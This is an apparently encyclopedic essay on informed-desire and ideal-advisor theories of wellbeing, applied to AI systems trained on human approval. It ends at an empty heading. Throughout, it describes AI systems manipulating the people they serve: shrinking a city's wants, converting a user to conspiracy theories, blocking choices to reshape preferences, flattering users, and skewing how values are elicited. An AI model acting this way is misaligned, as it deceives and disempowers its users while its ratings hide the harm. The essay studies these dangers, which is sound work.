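# Informed-desire and ideal-advisor tests for AI-shaped futures

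## What the test is and why it is proposed

An informed-desire test evaluates an outcome by what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. An ideal-advisor test evaluates it by what a fully informed version of a person would consider best for the person as she actually is. Philosophers developed both ideas as parts of theories of wellbeing, which try to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. Writers on artificial intelligence later took them up because developers usually want AI systems to bring about results that people approve of, and a system that can influence what people want can also influence whether they approve.

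An imagined city shows the difficulty. For twenty years, one AI system has run its tutoring, its news feeds and most people's daily schedules, and the developers have trained the system on satisfaction ratings. Many residents initially wanted things that were hard to provide, such as a say in how the city was run or work that stretched them. Meeting those wants raised the ratings slowly. Nudging people towards wants that were easier to satisfy, such as a pleasant chat or a well-chosen video, raised the ratings quickly, so the training favoured it. The city council no longer meets because nobody stands for election. Nobody is hungry or afraid, and every resident voted to keep the system at the last vote.

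Actual approval is the favourable verdict people in fact give, by rating, vote, purchase or reported satisfaction. This contented city does about as well as it could by that test. Informed approval is the verdict the same people would give if they had the relevant facts vividly in mind and reasoned without error. The residents do not know that the training favoured shrinking their wants over meeting them, and few of them can vividly imagine what it was like to argue a budget through a council. If they knew and could imagine all this, they might be appalled, and then the two tests would give different results. They might also still approve and regard the old ambitions as a nuisance.

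The unanimous vote cannot settle which is true. A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and this system would have produced a yes vote either way. An AI can also spoil the evidence without changing anyone's desires. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that an agent that learns its values by questioning people could question them when they are tired, or word the questions to get answers that serve its goals.

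### Desire theories and the problem of ignorance

Much of the philosophical support for treating approval as a measure of how people are doing comes from desire theories of wellbeing. In the simplest form, which Chris Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to. Stronger desires count for more. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person learns of it, so a resident who wants an honest newspaper and wrongly believes she has one has not got what she wants.

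The test is appealing because it defers to the person concerned. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, called this "preference autonomy", the principle that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Anyone who fears that an AI, or the company behind it, will impose its own idea of the good life has reason to like this principle.

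People want some things out of ignorance. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, crazy88, give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass that he believes holds water but that actually holds bleach. On the simplest desire theory, drinking it is good for him because he wants to.

A defender can reply that the man wants the contents of the glass only as a means to a drink of water, and that a sensible desire theory counts only what people want for its own sake. This answers the bleach case, but it works less well for Heathwood's own example, in which a person craving a slice of cherry pie has developed a severe cherry allergy without knowing it, because he wants the pie for its own sake. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things that would benefit them. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no desire for pineapple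 because he has never tasted it, though he would love it if he did.

The standard repair is to count the desires people would have if they knew, and vividly appreciated, all the non-evaluative facts. The facts must be non-evaluative because including one such as "this pie is bad for you" would make the definition rely on the notion it is meant to define. The idealisation is the imagined change from the person as she is to the person whose verdict counts. The starting self is the person before that change, with the desires she has at a particular time.

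Heathwood thinks the simple theory doesn't need the repair. On his view, eating the pie is good in itself for the allergic man but bad for him overall, because the sickness frustrates many of his later desires. This reply also works for the bleach, but it looks much weaker in the contented city, where people have few later desires to frustrate because the system has steered them out of having them. Addiction raises the same problem. The Happier Lives Institute points out in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) that becoming addicted can let a person fulfil many more desires than staying free of the drug would, yet addiction does not seem to make the person's life go better. If only fulfilled desires count, the best strategy is to create desires that are easy to fulfil. The Institute lists informed desires as one response. Another is to give priority to what people desire about their own desires,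 or about their lives as a whole.

In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI could make this repair. An AI with an accurate model of the thirsty man will predict that he drinks the bleach. If it can separate his ultimate values from his beliefs within that model, it can replace his beliefs with its own better ones, run the model again, and find that he should get water. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had recommended "ideal preference theories" of this general kind as a promising basis for machine ethics. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a version for all of humanity, in which a superintelligent AI would do what people would want if, among other things, they knew everything it knew.

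The glass is an easy case, though, because the man's underlying wants are fine and only his belief is wrong. In the contented city, the residents' wants have changed, and correcting their beliefs will help only if doing so changes what they want.

### The remedy in Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi

In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick began with Hobbes's view that whatever a man desires is what he calls good. He then raised the case of someone who drinks champagne knowing that it will disagree with him. The drinker foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they do not affect his desire enough. Sidgwick therefore wanted a forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual", and later versions of the test require facts to be vivid as well as known for the same reason.

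Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as whatever he would seek if he foresaw all the consequences of seeking it. He thought this insufficient, because some conduct changes people's desires so that they want their lesser good more than their greater. Such a man may live until death "the life of a contented pig" and never regret it, when he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, the consequences of all the courses of conduct open to him. Under this definition, the man's later satisfaction does not show that he chose his greater good, because the test is what he would have desired at the time of choosing if he had fully foreseen and imagined the alternatives.

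In the case of the contented city, much depends on the word "now" in Sidgwick's definition. If we apply the definition to a resident as she was twenty years ago, we evaluate the future city by the desires she had then, but if we apply it to her today, the idealisation starts from desires that the system has already shaped. Sidgwick was thinking of a person choosing his own conduct, so he did not need to say which version of a person the idealisation should start from when someone else has changed her.

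He also noticed that the definition appeals to people who distrust talk of value, because it uses only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no separate judgment of value. But he preferred another view, on which a person's good is what that person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), credited Sidgwick with the idea and applied it to whole lives. Rawls held that a person's good is determined by the plan of life he would choose, from those that meet the principles of rational choice, if he were fully aware of the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. Someone with poor information may follow a sensible plan and still miss his real good through no fault of his own. Like Sidgwick, Rawls thought that a lack of regret proves little, since the person might have found another plan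 far better had he considered it. Rawls wrote of someone who lives happily by impulse and thinks himself fortunate that "he may think so, but he may be deluded". Finding out means looking at the choices he would have made with full information.

Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a paper from the early 1990s, gives the plainest statement of the test. It distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in his choices and statements, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he possessed all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best, but his informed preference is for medicine A. Harsanyi acknowledged that informed preferences, unlike a purchase or a vote, cannot be observed directly.

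Even if a drug addict concludes, after carefully considering the facts, that he is better off not breaking the habit, Harsanyi would accept that as the man's true interest. He made exceptions for compulsion and self-deception, which in his view do not yield genuine preferences. Presumably he would also have to accept that if the city's residents carefully considered the facts and still preferred their light pleasures, nobody else would be entitled to overrule them.

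Philosophers call theories of this kind full-information accounts. The two most developed are Richard Brandt's, which requires desires to survive repeated confrontation with the facts, and Peter Railton's, which relies on an ideal advisor.

### Three claims about informed approval

Discussions of informed approval often run together three different claims about it.

The boldest claim is that informed approval makes things good. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes this as the view that something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, "if and only if, and because" that person would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after some idealisation. The word "because" means that those attitudes are the source of the value. Sobel likewise says that on such theories the right sort of desire grounds a person's good and does not merely track it. If that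 is correct, no further question remains about the contented city once its informed residents have given their verdict, because that verdict makes the city good or bad for them.

A more modest claim is that informed approval is evidence of what is good. Sobel reports an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. People keep the battery in a watch charged because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery would not matter. Someone who treats informed approval as evidence sees it as a well-kept watch, more reliable than actual approval but still capable of being wrong. Muehlhauser and crazy88 understand the AI proposals this way, as a technique an AI could use to learn what is of value to someone with reasonable but imperfect accuracy.

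Informed approval might also be a fair procedure for deciding what to do, whatever the truth about goodness. The model for this is the "veil of ignorance" in another part of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, where people choose principles of justice without knowing their class, their talents or even their conception of the good. No one can tailor the principles to suit himself, so what they agree on is fair. This argument does not carry over easily to informed approval, because the test adds information where Rawls removes it, and a fully informed resident knows exactly which arrangement would favour her. Anyone who defends informed approval as a fair procedure has to explain its fairness in another way, perhaps by arguing that it counts every resident's verdict and excludes the developers' own preferences.

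Later objections affect these claims very differently. A resident might condemn the city after learning the facts in one order, but endorse it after learning them in another, equally acceptable order. This would nearly defeat the claim that her informed approval makes the city good or bad for her because, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 note, a definition of value has to give a clear answer in every case. If her verdicts are treated as evidence, the conflict between them is an awkward but familiar problem. A procedure might need only a tie-breaking rule to resolve it.

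The bold claim largely survives even if nobody can work out what the informed residents would say. Discussing a related theory, Kawall (2006) argues in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that an account of what rightness consists in need not also be a method for making decisions. The evidential and procedural claims are more vulnerable, because a answer that nobody can work out can't be used as evidence, and residents could hardly be expected to accept a ruling as fair if they had no means of checking it. The practical proposals depend mainly on these two claims, since an AI has to act on some estimate of what people would approve, so the difficulty of computing the answer is a serious problem for them.

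### Ideal advisors and ideal observers

Full-information accounts concern what is good for a particular person, though they are easily confused with a theory about morality. Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's attack on these accounts, interpreted "What is good for me?" as "What would my fully informed self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?" The advisor is a version of the person asking and starts from the same character and concerns. We ask what she would want for her actual self, rather than what she wants for her fully informed self, because the actual person may need things, such as a map, that someone who already knows everything does not.

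Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, proposed in 1952, holds that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can imagine them vividly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* entry, the observer is also "disinterested", having no particular interests, and "dispassionate", incapable of emotion. Firth accepted that any plausible description of such a being would be "a partial description of God". Nir Ben-Moshe quotes this remark in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* and objects that an observer so far removed from human sensibilities gives people little reason to heed its verdict.

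In the contented city, Firth's theory would give a single moral verdict, provided that all ideal observers agree. Ideal advisors would give one verdict per resident, and a former councillor's advisor might well disagree with the advisor of a neighbour who always found meetings tedious. The AI system cannot have shaped the observer's personal interests, because the observer has none, but an advisor built from a present-day resident starts with whatever that resident has come to care about after twenty years of the system's influence.

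## Actual approval and how AI can shape it

### The case for actual approval

The most obvious advantage of actual approval is that anyone can check it. When the residents of the contented city vote to keep the system, an observer who distrusts the developers can count the ballots. Informed approval cannot be counted, as Harsanyi conceded, so any report of it is someone's estimate of what people would say in conditions they have never been in.

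People can also withdraw actual approval. A resident who voted yes this year can vote no next year, and she doesn't need a reason. Her informed self can't do this, because it exists only in somebody else's model. If the model misrepresents her, she can't correct it by voting.

Relying on actual approval leaves authority with the people affected. Experts may know better than a resident what will make her healthy, and perhaps even happy, but nobody can claim to know better than she does what she said. By contrast, if an official overrides a vote by claiming that the voters would have decided differently had they understood the issue, the voters can't refute the claim, because the official can treat every objection as further proof of how little they understand.

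In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use the AI assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) take a view of values that supports this side. They hold that each person has to discover her own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgments for hers risks disempowering her, even if its makers mean well.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add a practical argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They doubt that developers could ever obtain the idealised alternative. They see two routes to what a person truly wants. A system could work backwards from her biased and inconsistent feedback, but that requires a correct model of human bias, and they cite earlier proofs that no method can learn one in general. Or she could give feedback from a state of mind free of bias, but nobody can reach such a state (Firth's ideal observer would have to be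 omniscient). They conclude that developers will probably never have anything better than the changeable verdicts they can actually collect.

This is a strong case, and it works well when the thing people are judging doesn't change their judgment. A town can vote on a bridge, for example, and the bridge won't change what people want from one. But the right to withdraw approval protects people only while they might still want to use it, and an AI system that runs the schools and the news can stop them from wanting to.

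### A model in which the person can change

Most AI training treats human preferences as fixed. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and an agent takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the step. The agent's task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

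Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given where both are now and the action a.
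- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

The important addition to the transition function is θ′, the person's next cognitive state. The AI's action helps determine θ′, so the AI can alter her standards of evaluation just as it can alter the temperature of a room.

A person's "reward function" here means whatever the best available learning technique would produce if developers used it on her today. Existing techniques don't separate what she values from what she believes or feels, so a change in her reward function may reflect only a new false belief, which better information could correct.

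Carroll and colleagues decide whether an AI has influenced someone by comparing how she changes under its policy with how she would have changed if it had done nothing. Any difference counts as influence. A scoring method creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best makes such a difference. This incentive can arise without anyone intending it, as it did in the contented city, where training on ratings was enough to create it.

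### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Each act of influence scores −100 by his original standards and +100 by his altered ones.

Doing nothing earns 10 per step by Bob's original standards, judging by a second example in the appendix that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to his. Suppose whichever Bob is present scores each step. The original Bob gives the first act of influence −100, and the altered Bob gives each later one 100.

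| Horizon | Influence at every step, scored by the Bob of the moment | Do nothing | Influence at every step, scored by the original Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, leaving Bob alone scores better. From three steps on, converting him scores better, and each further step widens the gap by 90. The main text of the paper also puts the switch at three steps. (One appendix table puts it at two for Bob, but the same table puts it at three for the identical example, which fits the arithmetic.)

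Bob's ratings would show one bad day followed by steady delight, but they leave out what the last column shows. The original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories even for a future in which he has come to like them, and the altered Bob wants them even for a future in which he has recovered. No policy is best by both sets of standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

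### Real-time, final and initial reward

Bob's example uses real-time reward, which scores each step as the person evaluates it at that step. The total is the sum of R_θt over all steps t, where θt is the person's cognitive state at step t. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's cognitive state when she clicks.

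It has the fault shown in Bob's case, and Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem is fairly general. Their theorem covers cases with two cognitive states, predictable transitions and no way back from the second state to the first. If the person's long-run average score in the second state can be even slightly higher than the best average available in the first, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy moves her to the second. Any initial loss in score is finite, so the continuing gains eventually outweigh it.

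An AI can change people's preferences without persuading them. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player prefers carrying plates to carrying onions but comes to enjoy whatever she does most. Each dish takes three onions and one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she preferred carrying onions. A robot trained on her real-time reward can earn more reward by blocking the plates until she gives up and fetches onions.

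In another example, a person would rather the AI did nothing, both in her original state and in the altered state that its influence would produce. In her original state she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her altered state she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Two steps of inaction total 5 + 5 = 10, while influence followed by inaction totals 0 + 25 = 25, because she scores everything higher once altered. An AI that maximises real-time reward would therefore influence her, against her wishes in both states. An AI could raise satisfaction in the contented city in the same way, by making its residents score everything higher.

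A defender of real-time reward can answer that if the numbers for Bob are right, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and if that conclusion seems absurd, the original −100 was not negative enough. Carroll and colleagues reply that the original Bob could lower his score enough to outweigh all the later pleasure, but the altered Bob could then raise his scores in return, and the two could go on like this indefinitely. They add that summing the scores assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. Real-time reward may still give the right answer about Bob, but the reply shows that the ratings can't establish that it does.

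Final reward evaluates every step using R_θH, where θH is the person's cognitive state at the end of the process, because people often understand an experience better in hindsight. But the AI may have shaped the person who makes that final judgment. Even with a horizon of one step, final reward ignores the original Bob's objection and favors converting him, because the altered Bob gives his conversion 100, while an unaltered Bob gives inaction only 10.

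Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, since people compare responses after reading them. A response can win the comparison by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding awkward information. They imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food from now on. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the plan. Alice ends up content and endorses what the assistant did, though the same behaviour might have horrified her at the start.

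Initial reward instead scores every step by R_θ0, the standards the person had at the beginning. This seems to remove the motive for tampering, since changing the person's standards no longer changes the score. If Bob starts out in his natural state, it protects him. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on what its user, Charlie, endorses at the outset. If that includes unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would later have come to question them. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone who is locked in may repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

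Maximizing initial reward can even turn people against the standards they started with. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him averse to that life. By his initial standards, the AI should get him writing and keep him writing, even though he would then score every step of his new life at −10.

Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's but favours the later self, whereas the other examples might suggest protecting the earlier self and being suspicious of the later one. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, while the energised Diana scores it at +100 and wants the nudges to continue even when she is tired. Many people who recoil at what happens to Bob will feel that the energised Diana has the better view, although some will think the trainer should leave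 her alone. Because the scores and transitions are the same in both cases, any reason to side with the original Bob and the altered Diana has to come from outside the approval data.

Carroll and colleagues examine five other ways of scoring, including one that gives priority to an idealised person's verdict, and find drawbacks in all of them.

### What Claude's users approve of

Bob is a made-up example, with numbers chosen to make a point. Sharma and colleagues looked for situations like his in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

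They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the study mostly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make such an outcome more likely. It distinguishes three forms:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the AI could give the user false beliefs. A severe case is one in which the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information.
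- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgments to the AI. In a severe case she does so systematically, for instance by trusting only its ethical guidance.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values. In a severe case she does this with many decisions across different parts of her life.

A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each form in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

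By Anthropic's estimate, severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion potential, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would, even at this low rate, have about 76,000 daily with severe reality distortion potential.

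Sharma and colleagues measured user approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline.

The pattern changed when the transcript suggested that the harm had actually happened. When users appeared to have acted on Claude's output against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below the baseline. The share also fell for distorted value judgments, although the December sample had no detectable cases of these, so this result rests on the feedback data alone. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above the baseline, even though some appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational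 messages because of those beliefs.

People may well correct their approval once they see the consequences, unless the AI has changed what they believe, but these data are weaker evidence for that than they seem. The classifier recognised harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude that it made her do stupid things is unlikely to press thumbs up. It recognised false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with a thumbs up. The way the researchers found the cases therefore accounts for some of the contrast. Even so, approval ratings count a user as satisfied when she has come to believe that the police are stalking her and thanks the chatbot for helping her see it.

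User ratings have other limits. People choose whether to leave feedback, and probably do so more often when a conversation goes very well or very badly. A rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", a reading more favorable to actual approval. The users in these conversations mostly sought direction actively. They asked for scripts, what to do and who was right, and they rarely pushed back on the answers. Deferring can be reasonable, as it often is with a good doctor, and the study's own definitions don't count it as disempowerment in itself. If the wish to defer is lasting, a fully informed user might share it, and her thumbs up would then accurately reflect what she wants.

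One of the study's test cases makes this reading quite plausible. In an invented conversation, a tired user with a report due has not eaten by early afternoon and asks the AI to decide what they should do next. One response tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The study's grader marked the first response as supporting disempowerment. A preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people will prefer, scored the first response at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. On calm reflection, this user seems very unlikely to resent the first response.

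That comparison came from a test of whether such models make the problem worse. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering responses. They then sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked which ones a standard preference model favoured. Selecting responses by its scores barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. The preference model therefore did not correct the tilt in the thumbs data, but it did not simply reproduce it either, perhaps because its developers had trained it for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

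### Experiments on flattery and ratings

Unlike the thumbs data, an experiment can show people different answers and compare the ratings. Most of the relevant experiments concern sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

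The 2025 preprint of the paper reports that participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than the non-sycophantic ones, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also placed more trust in its competence and integrity. These results held whether participants read a hypothetical exchange or chatted with the model about a conflict of their own.

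People may choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. Many participants therefore seem to have known what they were choosing, rather than being deceived, and to have cared more about being understood than about getting advice.

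Approval rises with flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people evaluate responses to personal and workplace conflicts, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and competence ratings rose from the critical responses to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell with heavy flattery. Warmth ratings mostly fell too, but recovered at the most extreme level when the conflict concerned a personal relationship. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) is consistent with this. Its participants gave an ordinary AI their highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for an AI with a deliberately objective persona.

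So users do give lower ratings to blatant flattery, which counts in favour of actual approval. But training on ratings does not encourage a system to flatter blatantly. The ratings in these two experiments would steer it towards agreement mild enough to seem polite, and away from unsettling people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the odds of a participant becoming less confident in her opinion were about five times higher with the objective persona than with the ordinary AI, and participants also gave the objective persona the lowest ratings for respect.

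The experiments give better evidence about ratings than about the other half of Bob's story, in which the AI changes the standards behind the ratings. Some do find changes in how people judge. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) recorded participants' initial leanings on ten tasks. Chatting with an ordinary AI drew people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.18 points in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five. With a more sycophantic version, the effect was close to zero in the first five tasks and too small to distinguish from zero in the last five. People kept their first opinions more firmly with the sycophantic version, but this doesn't show a change in what they wanted.

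The main finding of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is the closest parallel to Bob's conversion. Over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. If that effect is general, a flattering system gains approval partly by lowering people's opinion of human interaction, and a survey asking them to compare the two would record this as a preference for the AI.

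## Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Bob's ratings could not show whether the AI had satisfied his wants or replaced them. Finding out would require examining the wants themselves. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the moral philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for doing this, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. He thought that facts and logic can weaken or strengthen a person's desires, even for things wanted for their own sake, and that a desire is rational if it can withstand them.

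Brandt was concerned with intrinsic desires. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a desire is intrinsic if it would persist even when the person stopped thinking about the probable consequences of getting what they want. The residents of the contented city want their chats and videos intrinsically.

### What the procedure involves

Brandt restricts the information to the accepted science of the person's own time, whatever else the publicly accessible evidence of that time supports, and the principles of logic. A man who took up smoking in 1900 might have lost the desire if he had known that smoking causes lung cancer, but scientists had not yet established the link, so his desire could still be rational by Brandt's standard.

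Suppose the only proof that the AI's training favoured shrinking people's wants is in the developers' private records. Brandt had no reason to consider such a case, but his restriction would exclude this proof because it is not publicly accessible. The residents could therefore go through the whole procedure without facing the fact that might have appalled them.

A person has to face only relevant information, which for Brandt means information that would affect the desire if the person thought about it. The person must bring it to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Merely knowing it is not enough, as Sidgwick's champagne drinker showed. The timing presumably matters because a reminder about cigarettes affects a smoker more when they are reaching for one than at other times. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of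 the Self, Volume I*, quotes a passage in which Brandt conceded that nobody can get every aspect of a choice adequately before the mind at once.

The reflection must also be value-free. Brandt rules out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. A doctor may describe a lung tumour to a smoker in as much detail as she likes, but she may not call smoking disgusting or rely on his admiration for her. According to Sennett, Brandt feared that any of these influences could introduce someone's values along with the facts. Piper replies that the procedure already contains values, because it ranks analysis and self-scrutiny above spontaneity and feeling. She doesn't fault Brandt for this, because she thinks rational discussion is impossible without those values.

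Brandt took only the parts of existing therapies that work by facts and logic, and despite its name, his procedure is not the school of treatment called cognitive psychotherapy. Whether a desire is rational depends on what would happen if the person underwent the procedure, so no one actually has to undergo it.

A desire is rational if it would survive the procedure, or if the procedure would produce it. The second possibility covers cases like Sobel's missing taste for pineapple. A desire that could not survive the procedure is irrational. Brandt drew the line here because people criticise beliefs by confronting them with evidence and logic, and he thought we can criticise desires only in a similar way, by showing what would become of them if evidence and logic influenced them as much as possible. Once the facts have had their full effect, no further criticism of this kind is possible.

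When Brandt calls a desire "rational", he means only that it is not irrational. He does not mean that people ought to have it. Sennett objects that Brandt has given no argument against a third category. Facts might destroy some desires, create or strengthen others, and leave the rest unchanged, and it would be natural to call this last group non-rational. If someone prefers green to blue, no fact is likely to change that, but it seems odd to say that the preference has passed a test. The choice of word matters in the contented city, because calling the residents' desires rational makes their situation sound good, when it may mean only that no fact makes any difference to those desires.

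### How desires go wrong

Brandt needed a reason to believe that facts can change intrinsic desires, and he found one in the conditioning psychology of his day. On this view, people acquire most of their desires by association. In classical conditioning, someone who has a neutral experience together with an innately pleasant one comes to respond to the neutral experience as they did to the pleasant one. In direct conditioning, the stimulus is the thought of a thing, so someone who repeatedly thinks of a pleasure while suffering something unpleasant will develop an aversion to that pleasure. Likings also spread to similar things through stimulus generalisation, and the closer the resemblance, the stronger the new liking.

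People can unlearn desires in corresponding ways, by pairing the desired thing with something unpleasant or by leaving out the pleasant thing that used to accompany it until the response dies away. Piper thinks a third technique, discrimination, matters most to Brandt's argument. The person reminds himself how the thing he now wants differs from what he originally liked. He can do this with facts alone, because Brandt treats telling oneself something as a stimulus in its own right.

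Piper illustrates this with a craving for condensed milk. An infant who associates being cared for with the taste of condensed milk may grow into an adult who craves the milk and neglects friendship. If he repeatedly and vividly reminds himself that milk and care are different, the craving should weaken. An adult whose parents punished him for playing might get over his aversion to relaxation and humour in the same way.

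Brandt described four kinds of mistaken desire, and Piper gives an example of each. Some desires rest on false beliefs. Someone may want to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents long to see him financially secure, when they care more about his happiness. Other desires are artificially aroused, meaning that advertising or cultural bias produced them without any experience of the thing itself. Many people, for example, dislike the idea of a low-prestige job that they would find satisfying. People also generalise from untypical cases, as when someone bitten once by a dog concludes that all dogs are apt to bite. Finally, a desire may be the after-effect of severe early deprivation, like a drive for wealth that began in childhood poverty.

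The last kind fits least well with the rest of the theory. Piper doubts that a man who wants to be rich will want it less after reflecting on his early poverty. He may congratulate himself on how far he has come and want it more. If she is right, Brandt has a problem, because the desire would pass his procedure, and on his own definitions a desire that passes isn't mistaken.

### A new definition of "good"

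Brandt offered "rationally desired" as a reforming definition of "good", a proposal to replace an unclear word with a clearer expression that serves the same purpose. He did not claim that this is what "good" means in ordinary English. Sennett quotes the two claims Brandt made for the definition. The first is that whenever a sentence containing "good" makes an "identifiable point", a sentence about rational desire can make the same point without any value word. The second is that we can use talk of rational desire to raise questions about our desires that "good" is not flexible enough to raise.

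Calling the definition a reform protects it from a standard objection. Someone can sensibly ask whether any rationally desired thing is really good, which would be a difficulty for a theory about what "good" means. Brandt can reply that he is recommending a different question that psychology could in principle answer. He then asked what moral code rational people would support for their society.

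Brandt still has to show that nothing worth keeping is lost when he replaces the old question, and Sennett is not convinced. R. M. Hare had argued that calling something good recommends it as well as describing it. Sennett suspects that Brandt would count a point as "identifiable" only if a description could capture it, which would leave out the recommendation. Piper reports Brandt's answer that calling something "rational" also recommends it. That is true in ordinary English, but Brandt has given "rational" a technical meaning, and whether the recommendation should carry over depends on which desires turn out to be rational in that sense.

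### An AI companion's praise

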